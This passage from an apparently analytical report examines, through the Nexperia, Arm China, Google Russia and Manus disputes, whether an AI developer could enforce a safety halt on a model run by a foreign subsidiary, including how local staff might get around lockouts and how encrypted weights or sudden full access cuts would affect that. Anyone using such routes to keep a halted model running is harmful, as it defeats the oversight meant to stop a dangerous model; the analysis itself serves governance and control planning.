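The next day the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. It barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, operations or staff for up to a year, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff. In a letter to parliament (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025), Karremans wrote that Zhang had been improperly moving production equipment, money and technology to a company of his own, and that there were plans to close or shrink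 Nexperia's European sites. He denied that the state had taken control of Nexperia, and said the government could block harmful decisions while ordinary production continued.

On 1 October, three top Nexperia executives asked the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that hears company management disputes, to step in. The court suspended Zhang the same day, according to the law firm CMS's *Europe's chip crisis* (2026). By 7 October it had also appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator. Wingtech still owned the shares but could no longer use most of the votes. It appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court and complained that the court had made its first decisions in a single day without hearing Wingtech's side, according to Just Auto's *Wingtech takes Nexperia control battle*.

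China responded on 4 October by requiring licences for exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Karremans told parliament that long waits for licences left customers short of chips and forced some to stop production. These first shortages began before headquarters had stopped any deliveries.

On 18 October the Chinese unit published a notice on WeChat telling its staff to follow only local management and reject instructions from abroad, as Caixin Global's *Nexperia’s China Unit Tells Staff to Ignore Dutch Head Office* (2025) reported. Headquarters' chief legal officer had emailed the same employees a conflicting message two days earlier.

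It is unclear whether headquarters stopped paying the Chinese unit's staff. Salary payments stopped and access to computer systems was cut on 18 October, according to a timeline attached to Caixin Global's *Wingtech Rebuts Nexperia Claims as Control Fight Threatens Global Chip Supply* (2025). But in the timeline attached to Caixin's October article, an employee confirmed that salaries had arrived on time and work was continuing as normal. Both accounts could be true if the Chinese unit had started paying staff with its own money. AI software wrote both timelines, so neither is strong evidence.

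In its *Update on company developments* (14 November 2025), Nexperia's headquarters said the Chinese unit had refused to pay for wafers and taken its companies' official seals without a legitimate reason. It said the unit had also opened unauthorised bank accounts, told customers to pay into them, and sent false information to customers, suppliers and staff. Wingtech replied that the real issue was the illegal removal of its rights as a shareholder, and accused headquarters of stalling while building a supply chain without China.

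Around the end of October, headquarters stopped shipping wafers to the Chinese plant, citing the unpaid bills. It said it had kept delivering throughout October and estimated that the Chinese unit had enough wafers and finished chips to last several months. It also offered to sell wafers directly to customers.

Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, after China had begun to exempt some exports from its controls. The suspension did not restore Wingtech's voting rights or Zhang's job. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) stressed that the court's measures were separate from the minister's order, and those measures are still in force a year later.

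### What the court found, and what came next

On 11 February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation of Nexperia. According to the court's summary, Rechtspraak's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, there were valid reasons to doubt that Nexperia had been properly managed. The company had handled a conflict of interest without due care. There were also indications that Zhang had changed the company's strategy without consulting colleagues as sanctions approached, and had restricted European managers' powers.

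The court also found that a rift had opened after October 2025 between the Chinese divisions and the rest of the company, severely disrupting production. But its summary contains no ruling on the seals, the bank accounts or the unpaid wafers, so headquarters' claims about them remain allegations. The judges can't decide whether there was mismanagement until the investigators report.

At 7:02 p.m. on 3 March, headquarters disabled the work accounts of every employee in China. They lost access to Office 365, which they used for email and documents, and to SAP, which manufacturers use to manage orders, stock and accounts. The Chinese unit told its customers about the cut, which disrupted parts of its production. Most operations had resumed by 6 March, according to Caixin.

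Each side then went to court in its own country. In May Wingtech sued several Nexperia companies and managers in China for 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion). A court in Dongguan froze assets worth 2.14 billion yuan in August. On 2 November the court barred the sale or transfer of shares, intellectual property and other assets, and set a fine of 100,000 yuan ($15,000) for each day of disobedience, according to Infobae's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia y revela demanda de 2.000 millones* (2026).

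Nexperia's headquarters sued in Amsterdam in early November. According to Wingtech, headquarters wants $2 billion from Wingtech, Zhang and two of Nexperia's own Chinese subsidiaries, partly because they allegedly built a separate, competing supply chain in China. Wingtech rejects the allegations, as The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages* reports.

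By then, Nexperia's headquarters could no longer see the Chinese unit's finances. Nexperia said in October that it had given Wingtech extensive information for Wingtech's accounts but had received no substantive answer to its own requests about the Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026).

The Enterprise Chamber ruled against Wingtech again on 11 November. According to Nexperia, the judges found that Wingtech's actions undermined the earlier rulings and amounted to an "abuse of law". Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) gives the details from Wingtech's stock-exchange filing. Wingtech had seven days to withdraw two claims in Dongguan. In one of them, it had demanded all the shares in Nexperia B.V. free of charge if the Dutch investigation continued. It also had to stop obstructing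 Nexperia's partnerships, financing and licensing. Most of these obligations carry a fine of €5 million per violation or per day, capped at €100 million per obligation and €300 million in total.

These fines may be too small to make Wingtech comply. If Wingtech broke one obligation every day, it would reach the €100 million limit after 20 days, and the overall maximum is about 7% of what it paid for Nexperia. Wingtech intends to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*. A Dutch court can collect most easily from Wingtech's property outside China, the most obvious of which is Nexperia.

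Wingtech says the court-appointed officials who now oversee Nexperia proposed splitting it, with Wingtech keeping the Chinese companies and outside investors taking control of the rest. The officials deny that they are currently seeking to divide Nexperia, but they accept that the Chinese subsidiaries have in effect separated from the group and that Wingtech controls them.

### What each of headquarters' actions achieved

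Headquarters and its allies tried to control the Chinese unit by dismissing its leader, withholding money and supplies, and cutting off computer access. None of these made the unit obey, although the loss of supplies greatly reduced what it could produce.

| Means | Did the Chinese unit change what it did? | How long did this take? | What did it cost customers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending the chief executive | It openly rejected orders from headquarters | 11 days after the October ruling | Little directly, but the suspension deepened a dispute that led to shortages |
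| Stopping wages, if headquarters did so | It kept working and collected its own revenue | Days or weeks | Uncertainty about which account to pay |
| Stopping wafers | It produced less and found Chinese suppliers | About nine months to reach trial production | Fewer chips, and the trouble of finding other suppliers |
| Disabling accounts | Parts of production were briefly disrupted | About three days until most work resumed | Probably some delays; no public estimate |

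Zhang's suspension worked in the Netherlands. An interim chief executive took over, and the European factories followed his orders. In China, Zhang's authority had never depended only on his job at Nexperia, because he had also founded its owner, Wingtech. The suspension left the people who sided with him in place. Local managers could expect Wingtech to protect them if they ignored orders from Nijmegen, and they may have expected it to punish them if they obeyed.

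Headquarters could not control the Chinese unit by withholding money, mainly because the unit had customers. Once those customers paid into the unit's own bank accounts, it could cover wages without funds from headquarters. The unit also withheld money from headquarters by refusing to pay for wafers. A parent that cuts off funding should expect any subsidiary that owes it money to stop paying too.

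Headquarters' best means of pressure was the supply of wafers, which the Chinese unit needed to make chips. The unit took most of a year to find a substitute. It began looking in the last quarter of 2025 and brought in larger wafers from Chinese manufacturers around the end of March. Yicai Global, which interviewed the head of the Chinese unit, reported that risk production, a trial stage before full output, took place in July and August. He expected all three main product lines to have a complete Chinese supply chain by the end of 2026.

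He had an obvious interest in sounding confident, and the Dongguan plant was still only recovering in September. But even if he was too optimistic, losing its wafer supply gave the Chinese unit a strong reason to become independent. Each month without wafers weakened the unit, but also brought it closer to not needing supplies from headquarters.

The wafer stop also hurt headquarters, which lost access to the plants that had handled most of its shipments. It is now adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and using outside manufacturers. Carmakers, which use Nexperia's chips to control basic functions such as headlights, airbags and anti-lock brakes, scrambled to find other sources, according to ClickOrlando's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* (2026). Nobody has published a reliable way to divide the damage between China's export controls and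 the wafer stop. The controls probably did more damage in October 2025, and the wafer stop probably did more once China began granting exemptions.

Cutting off the unit's computer access had surprisingly little effect. Headquarters had already locked out some Chinese employees in October, forcing them to do certain tasks by hand, and that may have given the unit five months to prepare for the full cut. The production machines were also in the unit's own buildings, and staff could keep running many of them without email.

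A drop in production was a setback for headquarters, which wanted the Chinese factories to keep working under its orders, but a safety committee that had ordered a halt would want that drop. By the committee's standard, the wafer stop partly succeeded for months, even though nobody in Dongguan agreed to it.

Refusal was also expensive for Wingtech. Yicai Global's *Wingtech's Shares Fall After Chinese Firm Loses Dutch Court Case* reports that the company forecast a net loss of 9 billion to 13.5 billion yuan for 2025, after profits in the first three quarters, and that a ratings agency downgraded it. Wingtech still did not concede, presumably because it would have lost control of a company that had cost it $4.9 billion.

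### Arm China

Arm is a British company whose chip designs are in nearly all smartphones. In 2018 it sold 51% of its Chinese business to investors led by Hopu, a Chinese private equity firm. The resulting joint venture, Arm China, had the exclusive right to license Arm's designs in China.

In June 2020 Arm China's board voted 7–1 to remove Allen Wu, its chairman and chief executive. Arm and Hopu said he had failed to disclose conflicts of interest involving an investment firm he had set up. Wu denied wrongdoing and disputed the vote. He was still the company's legal representative and kept its official seal, so he could go on acting for it. Arm China announced on its social media account that he was still in charge.

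The board could not register a successor while Wu had the seal and the registration papers. He also had influence as a shareholder through investment vehicles he controlled, which held roughly 17% according to press reports. Lawsuits over his removal added to the delay. Arm was the largest shareholder, but its 49% stake did not let it act alone. It needed Hopu and other investors to stay on its side, and then needed local officials to accept their decision.

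Wu lost his position in April 2022, nearly two years after the first vote, when the board voted again and appointed two joint chief executives, Liu Renchen and Eric Chen. This time the authorities in Shenzhen registered Liu as legal representative, which allowed the new managers to have a new seal made. Wu and some employees still objected, but he no longer had the official status to act for the company.

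A few weeks earlier, Arm had moved its shares in its Chinese joint venture to a company controlled by SoftBank, Arm's owner, and kept an indirect interest of about 5%. This arrangement made it easier for Arm to sell its own shares to the public before settling who ran the venture.

At Nexperia, the ultimate owner supported the people who refused orders, so that dispute is better evidence of what happens when an owner and a court disagree over who may give them. At Arm China, investors with a majority of the shares opposed one manager, and he still held out for almost two years. His case is better evidence of the practical value of a seal and a registration.

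Arm's obvious way to put pressure on Arm China was to withhold its designs. But Arm earned roughly a fifth of its revenue through Arm China in those years, so cutting it off completely would have cost Arm a lot of money and left Chinese customers without a normal way to buy licences. Arm China kept trading throughout the dispute.

### How far an AI developer resembles a chip company

Nexperia's plants use up wafers every day, so a supplier that stops deliveries can wait for the stock to run out. Running an AI model, however, does not use up its weights. Tarn China already has a complete copy of the weights and its own machines, and it can get everything else it needs in Shanghai, so Tarn, Inc. has no supplies it can withhold to stop the current model from running.

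Tarn could withhold the next model, security fixes and technical help. This puts Tarn China in roughly the same position as Arm China, which had Arm's existing designs but relied on Arm for new ones. A unit cut off from new products gradually loses customers as rivals improve. That might persuade a manager to resume negotiating after a year, but the safety committee wanted the model shut off by the evening.

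Tarn Ireland is at the other extreme, because it has no copy of the model and Tarn's engineers can cut off its customers remotely. This would resemble Nexperia's cutoff in March 2026, when Dongguan's staff lost their email but still had a factory. The effect would be much greater, because Tarn Ireland would have nothing to sell, even if Tarn left its staff's email on.

Many real subsidiaries would fall between these two. A foreign laboratory might have the weights on machines in its own building but depend on headquarters for log-ins, monitoring and software. Headquarters could lock the staff out, but Nexperia's experience suggests that the staff would soon look for a way around the lockout. They might well find one within days if they could reset the machines and read the weights. Resetting the machines would not help them if the weights were encrypted and only headquarters could issue the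 keys.

Nexperia also cut access in two stages. A developer that cut only some access first would give the laboratory time to copy files and create its own accounts. The developer should therefore be ready to cut all access at once, though this would be harsh on staff who might have followed an emailed instruction.

A new training run is closer to the wafer case, because it needs a large and continuing supply of computing. Nexperia's Chinese unit took about nine months to replace wafers for simple, mature chips, with help from established local manufacturers. Replacing the computing and expertise behind a leading AI model would probably be harder. But Tarn China could continue training the model it already had, or build on another developer's published weights.

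Customers can also undermine headquarters' attempt to cut off a subsidiary. According to headquarters, Nexperia's Chinese unit asked its customers to pay it directly. Hospitals or banks that relied on Tarn China's model might go further and offer the company money or machines, especially if they thought the committee had overreacted.

An AI developer may have less to lose than Nexperia did from cutting off a foreign subsidiary. Nexperia's headquarters in Nijmegen could hardly do without the Dongguan plant, so carrying out a threat to cut it off would also hurt headquarters. A developer whose foreign subsidiary only sells access to its models or does research can cut it off and still train and serve those models elsewhere. That should make the developer's threats more credible, although it would also lose researchers and possibly a copy of the weights.

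Losing access to a subsidiary's financial information would matter even more if headquarters were trying to halt its work. Nexperia could at least see from the market whether its Chinese unit was shipping chips. A laboratory running a model for its own research might leave no such trace, so Tarn, Inc. could be told by email that the machines were off and have no way to check.

### Two disputes in one country

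The Nexperia and Arm China cases can't be used to estimate how often subsidiaries refuse orders, because both are famous for refusal. Thousands of foreign subsidiaries close offices, withdraw products and change managers when headquarters tells them to, and few newspapers report it. Nexperia also had subsidiaries that obeyed. Headquarters said in November 2025 that all its sites outside China were operating as normal, and Karremans confirmed that the plants in Malaysia and the Philippines were delivering as usual. Those subsidiaries had the same suspended chief executive and the same Chinese owner as the one in Dongguan.

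The location surely made some difference. Wu's seal and registration mattered because Chinese companies use them to prove authority, and Wingtech could go to a court in Dongguan that was willing to freeze Nexperia's assets. The Chinese government also had a strong interest in who controlled a large chip company. But with only two cases, both in China, there is no way to separate the effect of Chinese law from that of government support or a powerful shareholder. The cases are also no evidence that managers in Dublin or Tokyo would obey headquarters, since neither dispute involved them.

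In both disputes, a rival with a claim to the company helped people refuse orders, and Tarn China has no such rival. Zhang's supporters could say they were following the rightful owner, and Wu owned shares and could argue over a disputed vote. The general manager in Shanghai would be defying her company's only shareholder, and her staff would know it. That makes an ordinary wholly owned subsidiary like Tarn China more likely to comply, even in China, unless the government or another investor offers to take Tarn's place.

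Finally, Nexperia's staff had to choose between two sets of managers who both wanted them to keep working. Staff might resist an order to stop work more if they feared for their jobs, or less if they had read alarming test results and would still be paid. A better test would cover many foreign subsidiaries ordered to withdraw a profitable product, including those that complied promptly and never ended up in court.

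## How states freeze, seize or redirect a developer's resources

A government can overrule both a parent company and its subsidiary, as the Dutch minister did at Nexperia. It can freeze property, forbidding the owner to move or use it, or seize it, taking it from the owner and possibly selling it to pay a debt. It can also redirect resources, for example by making a cloud company serve the army before its other customers.

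The officials and judges who hold these powers often have no particular interest in AI safety, but their orders can determine whether headquarters has the money, machines and staff to carry out a halt.

### Court freezing orders

Anyone with a serious claim for money can ask a court to freeze the other side's assets before it decides the case. In England the claimant has to show a good arguable case and a real risk that the defendant will hide or move the assets. The order can cover bank accounts, shares, equipment and debts others owe the defendant. A judge can grant it the same day without hearing the defendant, who can then ask the court to lift it. The claimant normally has to promise to compensate the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong.

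An English freezing order can cover assets in any country because it binds the defendant personally. But a bank in Tokyo generally doesn't have to act on it until a Japanese court agrees. American federal courts are more restrained, since the US Supreme Court held in *Grupo Mexicano* (1999) that they cannot freeze a defendant's unrelated assets just to keep money available for damages.

In August 2024 Alexandre de Moraes, a judge on Brazil's Supreme Court, froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, over fines owed by X, Elon Musk's social network. X had refused to block certain users and had just closed its Brazilian office after Moraes threatened to arrest its legal representative. X and SpaceX were then separate companies with different shareholders, but Moraes treated them as one economic group under Musk.

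Another Supreme Court judge rejected Starlink's challenge to the freeze. Starlink offered its customers free service while it couldn't collect payments. It also refused to block X on its network until it got its money back, but complied within days. On 13 September Moraes had the banks transfer 18.35 million reais (about $3.3 million) to the state to cover X's fines, and released the accounts. About 11 million reais, roughly 60% of the total, came from Starlink.

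The freeze covered only accounts in Brazil, where courts are unusually willing to treat related companies as one. Still, a developer can't assume that one subsidiary's cash is safe from a fine on another, particularly if the same person publicly runs both.

### How Google's Russian subsidiary went bankrupt

Google suspended the accounts and YouTube channels of three Russian media companies because of international sanctions. Russian courts ordered it to restore them and imposed penalties that would grow until it complied, according to Hill Dickinson's *Who wants to be a nonillionaire?* (2025). In spring 2022 bailiffs seized the bank account of Google's Russian subsidiary, which then couldn't pay its staff or suppliers. The subsidiary sought bankruptcy that June with debts of more than 19 billion roubles and assets of 3.5 billion, according to Dagens' *Russia demands US$2.1 Billion from Google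 Ireland*.

The subsidiary had no contract with the media companies and was not a party to their lawsuits, as the law firm Stevens & Bolton points out. The bailiffs presumably chose it because it had property in Russia. Freezing its money closed the office, but Google kept offering Russians its free services, including search and YouTube, from abroad. This suggests that a state would need more than a bank order to halt an AI model running on foreign machines.

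The penalties eventually passed £1.85 octillion, which the English judge Mr Justice Henshaw estimated was about 20 trillion times the world's GDP (Godhe, 2025, *English High Court Restrains Enforcement of a £1.85 Octillion Russian Judgment*). According to the Law Gazette, the media companies tried to collect in countries that had not "boycotted" Russia and made the most progress in South Africa and Turkey.

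On Friday 16 August 2024, Google asked the High Court in London to stop the three companies from enforcing their judgments outside Russia. It had a temporary injunction by Monday, and Mr Justice Henshaw made it final in January 2025. Google argued that its contracts required disputes to go to London arbitration or the English courts. It had waited years to apply, but Candey's *Anti-Enforcement Injunctions* notes that a long delay does not always prevent such an injunction, for instance if an earlier one would have been futile. Transnational Dispute Management's *Google LLC and Anor v NAO Tsargrad Media and Ors* (2025) says Russia had already taken assets worth more than £50 million from the subsidiary, and the injunction did not recover them.

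### Insolvency in more than one country

A company, its directors or an unpaid creditor can usually start insolvency proceedings. A trustee or administrator then takes charge of everything the company owns and can reclaim some of its earlier payments. In the United States, a bankruptcy filing immediately halts most creditors' claims. Creditors and former owners can contest the trustee's decisions in court, which can take years.

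Under American law, a bankruptcy estate includes the company's property anywhere in the world, but enforcing this abroad depends on the cooperation of foreign courts. Within the EU, main insolvency proceedings in one member state automatically take effect in nearly all the others. The United States, Britain and Japan have adopted a United Nations model law that lets a foreign trustee ask their courts for recognition. China has not, so a foreign trustee seeking recognition there has to rely on a treaty or on Chinese courts accepting that the trustee's home country would recognize Chinese proceedings in return.

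The trustee of Google's Russian subsidiary, Valery Talyarovsky, has used these powers against the rest of the Google group. In December 2021 the subsidiary paid its American parent, Google International LLC, a dividend of 9.49 billion roubles and paid another 500 million in tax. A Moscow court ruled in 2024 that the payments had harmed creditors and ordered the parent to return about 10 billion roubles. By August 2026 Talyarovsky had taken that judgment to ten other countries, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

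His other, much larger claim concerns the prices companies in the group charged each other. The Russian subsidiary sold advertising for Google Ireland and kept 20% of the revenue until 2018, when Google Ireland cut this to 3% for large accounts and 1.5% for other customers, according to JDN's *1,9 milliard d'euros d'avoirs de Google France gelés*. In March 2026 a Moscow court ordered Google Ireland to return 101.7 billion roubles, about €1.12 billion. Interest added more than half that amount. Google Ireland lost two appeals and took the case to Russia's Supreme Court in October.

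| Country | Claim | What the trustee has obtained |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Dividend | A court froze the parent's local assets in May 2025 and recognised the Russian judgment in October |
| France | Dividend | A freeze of about €110m in December 2025, which a judge lifted in November 2026; the trustee's side plans to appeal |
| Belgium | Dividend | A freeze of €115m in June 2026 |
| Spain | Dividend | A Madrid court agreed to hear the case |
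| France | Advertising revenue | A provisional seizure of up to €1.9bn, served on 25 November 2026 |

Google France owes Google Ireland the €1.9 billion for advertising, so the seizure interrupts a payment between two solvent subsidiaries outside Russia. The amount seized may be smaller. William Julié, the Russian subsidiary's lawyer in France, told JDN that his side presumes such debts exist and expects to learn their size from the seizure.

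A Paris court must now decide whether to enforce the Russian judgment. French judges check that the foreign court had a real connection with the case, that the judgment is compatible with French public policy and that nobody obtained it by fraud. Google Ireland argued in Moscow that the subsidiary's margins were normal for the market and that the claim came too late. A French judge might well doubt that an American company could get a fair hearing in Moscow after 2022. But even if Google wins, the seizure could tie up its money for months.

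Careful treasurers make payments like the disputed dividend in normal times to avoid leaving cash abroad. Google will need evidence that the subsidiary could pay its debts when it paid the dividend, and that the prices companies in the group charged each other were fair. Any developer that brings profits home early should therefore keep the same evidence.

If Tarn, Inc. entered Chapter 11, the US bankruptcy procedure for reorganising a company, its safety committee could still order a halt. An American parent in Chapter 11 normally keeps its own directors under a court's supervision. Creditors might object, however, that a halt would destroy the company's most valuable asset.

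### Sanctions and emergency economic powers

The US president can impose sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act after declaring an emergency over a serious threat from abroad. The Treasury can then block property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. A block takes effect immediately and covers property in the United States or held by American citizens and companies anywhere. It also applies to companies at least half owned by people on the sanctions list. The Act is poorly suited to use against a wholly American developer, but the Treasury could use it to block a foreign investor's stake or a payment to a foreign laboratory.

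EU sanctions need the agreement of every member state. They bind EU citizens and companies wherever they are, and foreign companies for any business they do in the EU. A company on the EU's sanctions list can ask the EU's General Court to remove it, and a company on the American list can apply to the Treasury or sue. In both cases, the company's accounts usually stay frozen in the meantime.

Sanctions can cut off a computer service in a country that never imposed them. On 18 July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian oil company Rosneft owned about 49%. India and the United States had not sanctioned it. Four days later Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services, although Nayara said it had paid for its licences in full. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the service by 30 July, before the court ruled.

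Microsoft's suspension of service to Nayara lasted about a week. Microsoft may have found a lawful way to serve the company without using its European staff, or it may have decided that it had read the sanctions too cautiously. A developer that withdrew a model from an Indian refinery on safety grounds could face a similar lawsuit. If it had no contractual right to suspend the service, a judge might order it to restore access while the case continued.

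### Export controls on chips and models

The US Commerce Department decides which chips, software and technology need a licence to leave the country. It can impose a new requirement on one company by letter, with immediate effect. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that selling H20 chips to China would require a licence, and Nvidia estimated the change would cost it up to $5.5 billion. A company can apply for a licence or appeal within the department, but the law sharply limits its right to go to court.

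Export controls still apply after goods leave the country. A company in Singapore may need an American licence to send American chips on to Shanghai, and some controls also cover chips made abroad with American technology. Export controls don't bring back chips that have already arrived, although the owner may lose access to repairs and updates.

In January 2025 the department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful unpublished models. In May, days before companies had to comply, it announced that it would withdraw the rule. Such a control could have prevented Tarn from sending the weights to Shanghai. Once the copy is there, a new control might make it harder to halt the model. Tarn's engineers could probably still email an instruction to stop, but they might need a licence to send software that shuts the model down safely.

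### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

Under the Defense Production Act, the US government can mark a contract as a "rated order", which the supplier must normally accept and fill before ordinary orders. The Act gives this power to the president, who has delegated it to departments including Defense and Commerce. Congress has to renew most of the Act periodically.

A supplier usually has ten or fifteen working days to accept or reject a rated order. It may reject the order if it doesn't supply the product or service, or if the government refuses its usual terms. A supplier that wrongly refuses can face a court order and, if the refusal was wilful, criminal penalties. The Act binds suppliers in the United States. To get priority from a foreign company, the US government generally has to ask that company's government.

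The most direct danger for an AI developer is losing its computing power. The Pentagon could place a rated order under the Defense Production Act with Amazon or Oracle, which would then have to move machines from the developer's work to the military's. The Act protects suppliers from liability for damages that result from complying, so the developer probably could not recover its losses from the cloud company.

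It is less clear whether the government could order a developer to supply a model its safety committee had halted. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the Act but never used it, so no court decided the question. The developer could argue that it may reject the order because it no longer supplies the model. The government could reply that the developer still has the weights and the machines and sold the same service a week earlier. The developer's argument seems stronger against an order to build a new version without restrictions, because it has never sold such a version.

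### Foreign-investment orders and the Manus case

Many governments can block a foreign takeover on national security grounds, and some can undo one after the buyer has paid. In the United States, an interagency committee reviews such deals, normally for up to 90 days, and the president then has 15 days to decide. Courts cannot review the president's finding that a deal threatens security, but a company can argue in court that it had no fair chance to respond. The committee can order a foreign owner to sell an American business but has no direct power over the owner's operations elsewhere.

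China has a similar system, and used it in 2026 against Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research and coding. Engineers at a Beijing company had built early versions. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in mid-2025, and Meta announced the purchase that December. Press estimates of the price ranged from $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

On 27 April 2026, the security-review office of China's National Development and Reform Commission banned Meta's acquisition of Manus and ordered the parties to withdraw from it. The decision was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). China had never before used its security-review rules to undo a completed deal. Meta could not appeal, because Chinese law makes such decisions final.

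The sale was between an American buyer and a Singaporean company, so China needed some connection to it. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* suggests that the office found one by treating Manus as a continuous "project" that began in China, regardless of which company now owned it. Manus's Beijing company also still existed because Manus had not finished closing it, according to Mint's *China Bans Meta’s Acquisition of Manus on National Security Grounds*.

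Chinese officials also called the founders, chief executive Xiao Hong and chief scientist Ji Yichao, to Beijing in March. Five sources told Reuters that the authorities then barred both men from leaving the country (*China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*). The Wall Street Journal described this as guidance, not a formal ban, and China's commerce ministry said it was not aware of the matter. Both men worked for Meta by then, so Meta had to consider what might happen to them if it refused to unwind the acquisition.

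Meta said the deal was entirely legal but complied with the order. Stan (2026) reports in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* that by June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told its staff to stop using the product, while Manus's founders sought $1 billion to buy the company back. In August Manus deleted data that some users had generated since the takeover and let them restore it from backups. Manus resumed independent operations on 1 September, about four months after the order.

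On 8 October Manus's parent announced a funding round of more than $500 million, led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). Meta therefore no longer has an owner's power to stop the Manus agent anywhere, including in countries where nobody objected to the sale. The order could not erase everything the two companies had learned from each other during months of working together, which, according to Chambers, makes a complete reversal almost impossible.

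The United States imposed a different solution on TikTok. Its Chinese owner, ByteDance, was left with 19.9% of a joint venture formed in January 2026 for the American business. To withdraw an unsafe feature from the American app, ByteDance would need the other owners' agreement or a contractual right to do so.

### The European Commission and dangerous models

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026.

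A developer that ignores this request, as the Act calls it, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about $138 million. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion, so the maximum fine in 2027 will be more than $990 million.

The procedure is unlikely to stop a model within hours. The Commission may first demand documents, test the model and hold talks with the developer, which can offer binding commitments instead of withdrawing the model. The developer can then challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but the challenge does not automatically suspend it.

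The Commission's power covers only the European market. Tarn could comply by ending service in Europe while still selling the same model in Japan and training its successor in the United States. A recall would also be hard to complete if customers had copies on isolated networks. But headquarters might find it awkward to explain to other governments why it still offered a model judged too dangerous for Europe, so the withdrawal could well spread to other countries.

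### Attorneys general and charitable assets

In the United States, a state attorney general can sue to make a charity use its assets for their public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could ask a judge to block a transfer of the OpenAI nonprofit's assets, remove its directors, or enforce the promises OpenAI made when it restructured.

An attorney general's clearest target is the nonprofit's stake in the public benefit corporation (PBC) and its right to appoint the PBC's directors. An attorney general would find it harder to reach the PBC's bank accounts, and harder still to reach an Irish subsidiary's. A court could order the nonprofit to use its votes, and the order would then have to pass down the group in the usual way.

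A judge can grant an emergency order within days if charitable assets are about to disappear. Ordinary supervision is much slower. The two attorneys general, for example, spent about a year examining OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI could contest any order in the state's courts. This route would be much less useful at Anthropic, because Anthropic, PBC is a business with a public purpose, not a charity.

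### When one state commands a stop and another forbids it

When states give a developer conflicting orders, the orders usually reach headquarters through different companies in its group. Google's managers in California had to follow American sanctions, while Russian orders to restore the media companies' accounts put people and property in Moscow at risk. Google could obey American law everywhere and write off its Russian subsidiary. The subsidiary's staff lost their employer even though they had no power to restore a YouTube channel.

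Suppose Washington orders Tarn to end all technical support for its Shanghai laboratory, and Beijing forbids the laboratory to comply. Tarn's American engineers would probably stop work because they could be prosecuted at home, but the general manager in Shanghai would probably keep the machines running because she could be punished there. The group would then lose control of the model, even though its staff in each country had obeyed the local government.

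A blocking statute is a law that forbids companies from complying with certain foreign laws. The EU's 1996 statute covers a list of American sanctions, mainly on Cuba and Iran. European companies need the European Commission's permission to obey them, and anyone harmed by a company that obeys them without permission can claim damages.

A statute that forbids companies to obey another country's sanctions is hard to enforce because companies seldom have to explain why they ended a contract. In 2018 the German company Telekom Deutschland stopped serving Bank Melli, an Iranian bank under American sanctions, without giving a reason. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that if the evidence suggests a company was obeying the sanctions, the company has to prove it had another motive. But the court also told German judges to consider the losses Telekom might suffer in the United States, where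 its group earned about half its revenue.

China has broader laws. Under 2021 rules, its commerce ministry can order companies not to comply with a foreign law it considers unjustified, and it can grant exemptions. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, passed the same year, forbids anyone to carry out, or help carry out, a foreign state's discriminatory measures against Chinese citizens and organisations. Anyone harmed can sue in a Chinese court. The government can also bar people and companies involved in such measures from the country and freeze their property.

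The general manager of Tarn China could cite this law to refuse a shutdown order from headquarters, arguing that the order carries out American policy against a company registered in China. Her argument would be fairly strong if Tarn had stopped the model only in China on an order from the US government, but weak if Tarn's own committee had stopped it everywhere because of test results.

Headquarters can therefore protect its Chinese staff by recording its own reasons for a halt, applying the halt in every country and showing the evidence to the people who must carry it out. It should not present a government's order as its own decision. Emails revealing the order would probably come out in a lawsuit, and local staff who had repeated the false explanation in good faith would then face the consequences.

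### What safety decision-makers could ask a court to do

A safety committee cannot impose sanctions, export controls or a European recall, but it could persuade its company to go to court. The committee usually can't sue in its own name, because the company holds the contracts and the intellectual property. Unless the committee has the power to start a lawsuit on the company's behalf, it would first have to convince the board.

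The most useful order would be an injunction requiring a partner to stop using a model. American federal courts generally require the applicant to show that it is likely to win the case and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order. They also weigh the harm to the other side and the public interest. English judges ask whether there is a serious issue to try, whether damages would be enough, and where the balance of convenience lies.

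Danger alone would rarely satisfy either test, because the partner must also be violating the company's legal rights. If Tarn's licence lets it suspend the model on safety grounds, and the telecoms operator ignores a suspension notice, Tarn has a good claim for breach of contract and perhaps copyright infringement. But if the operator has an unconditional right to use the model for three years, Tarn's test results would not change that right.

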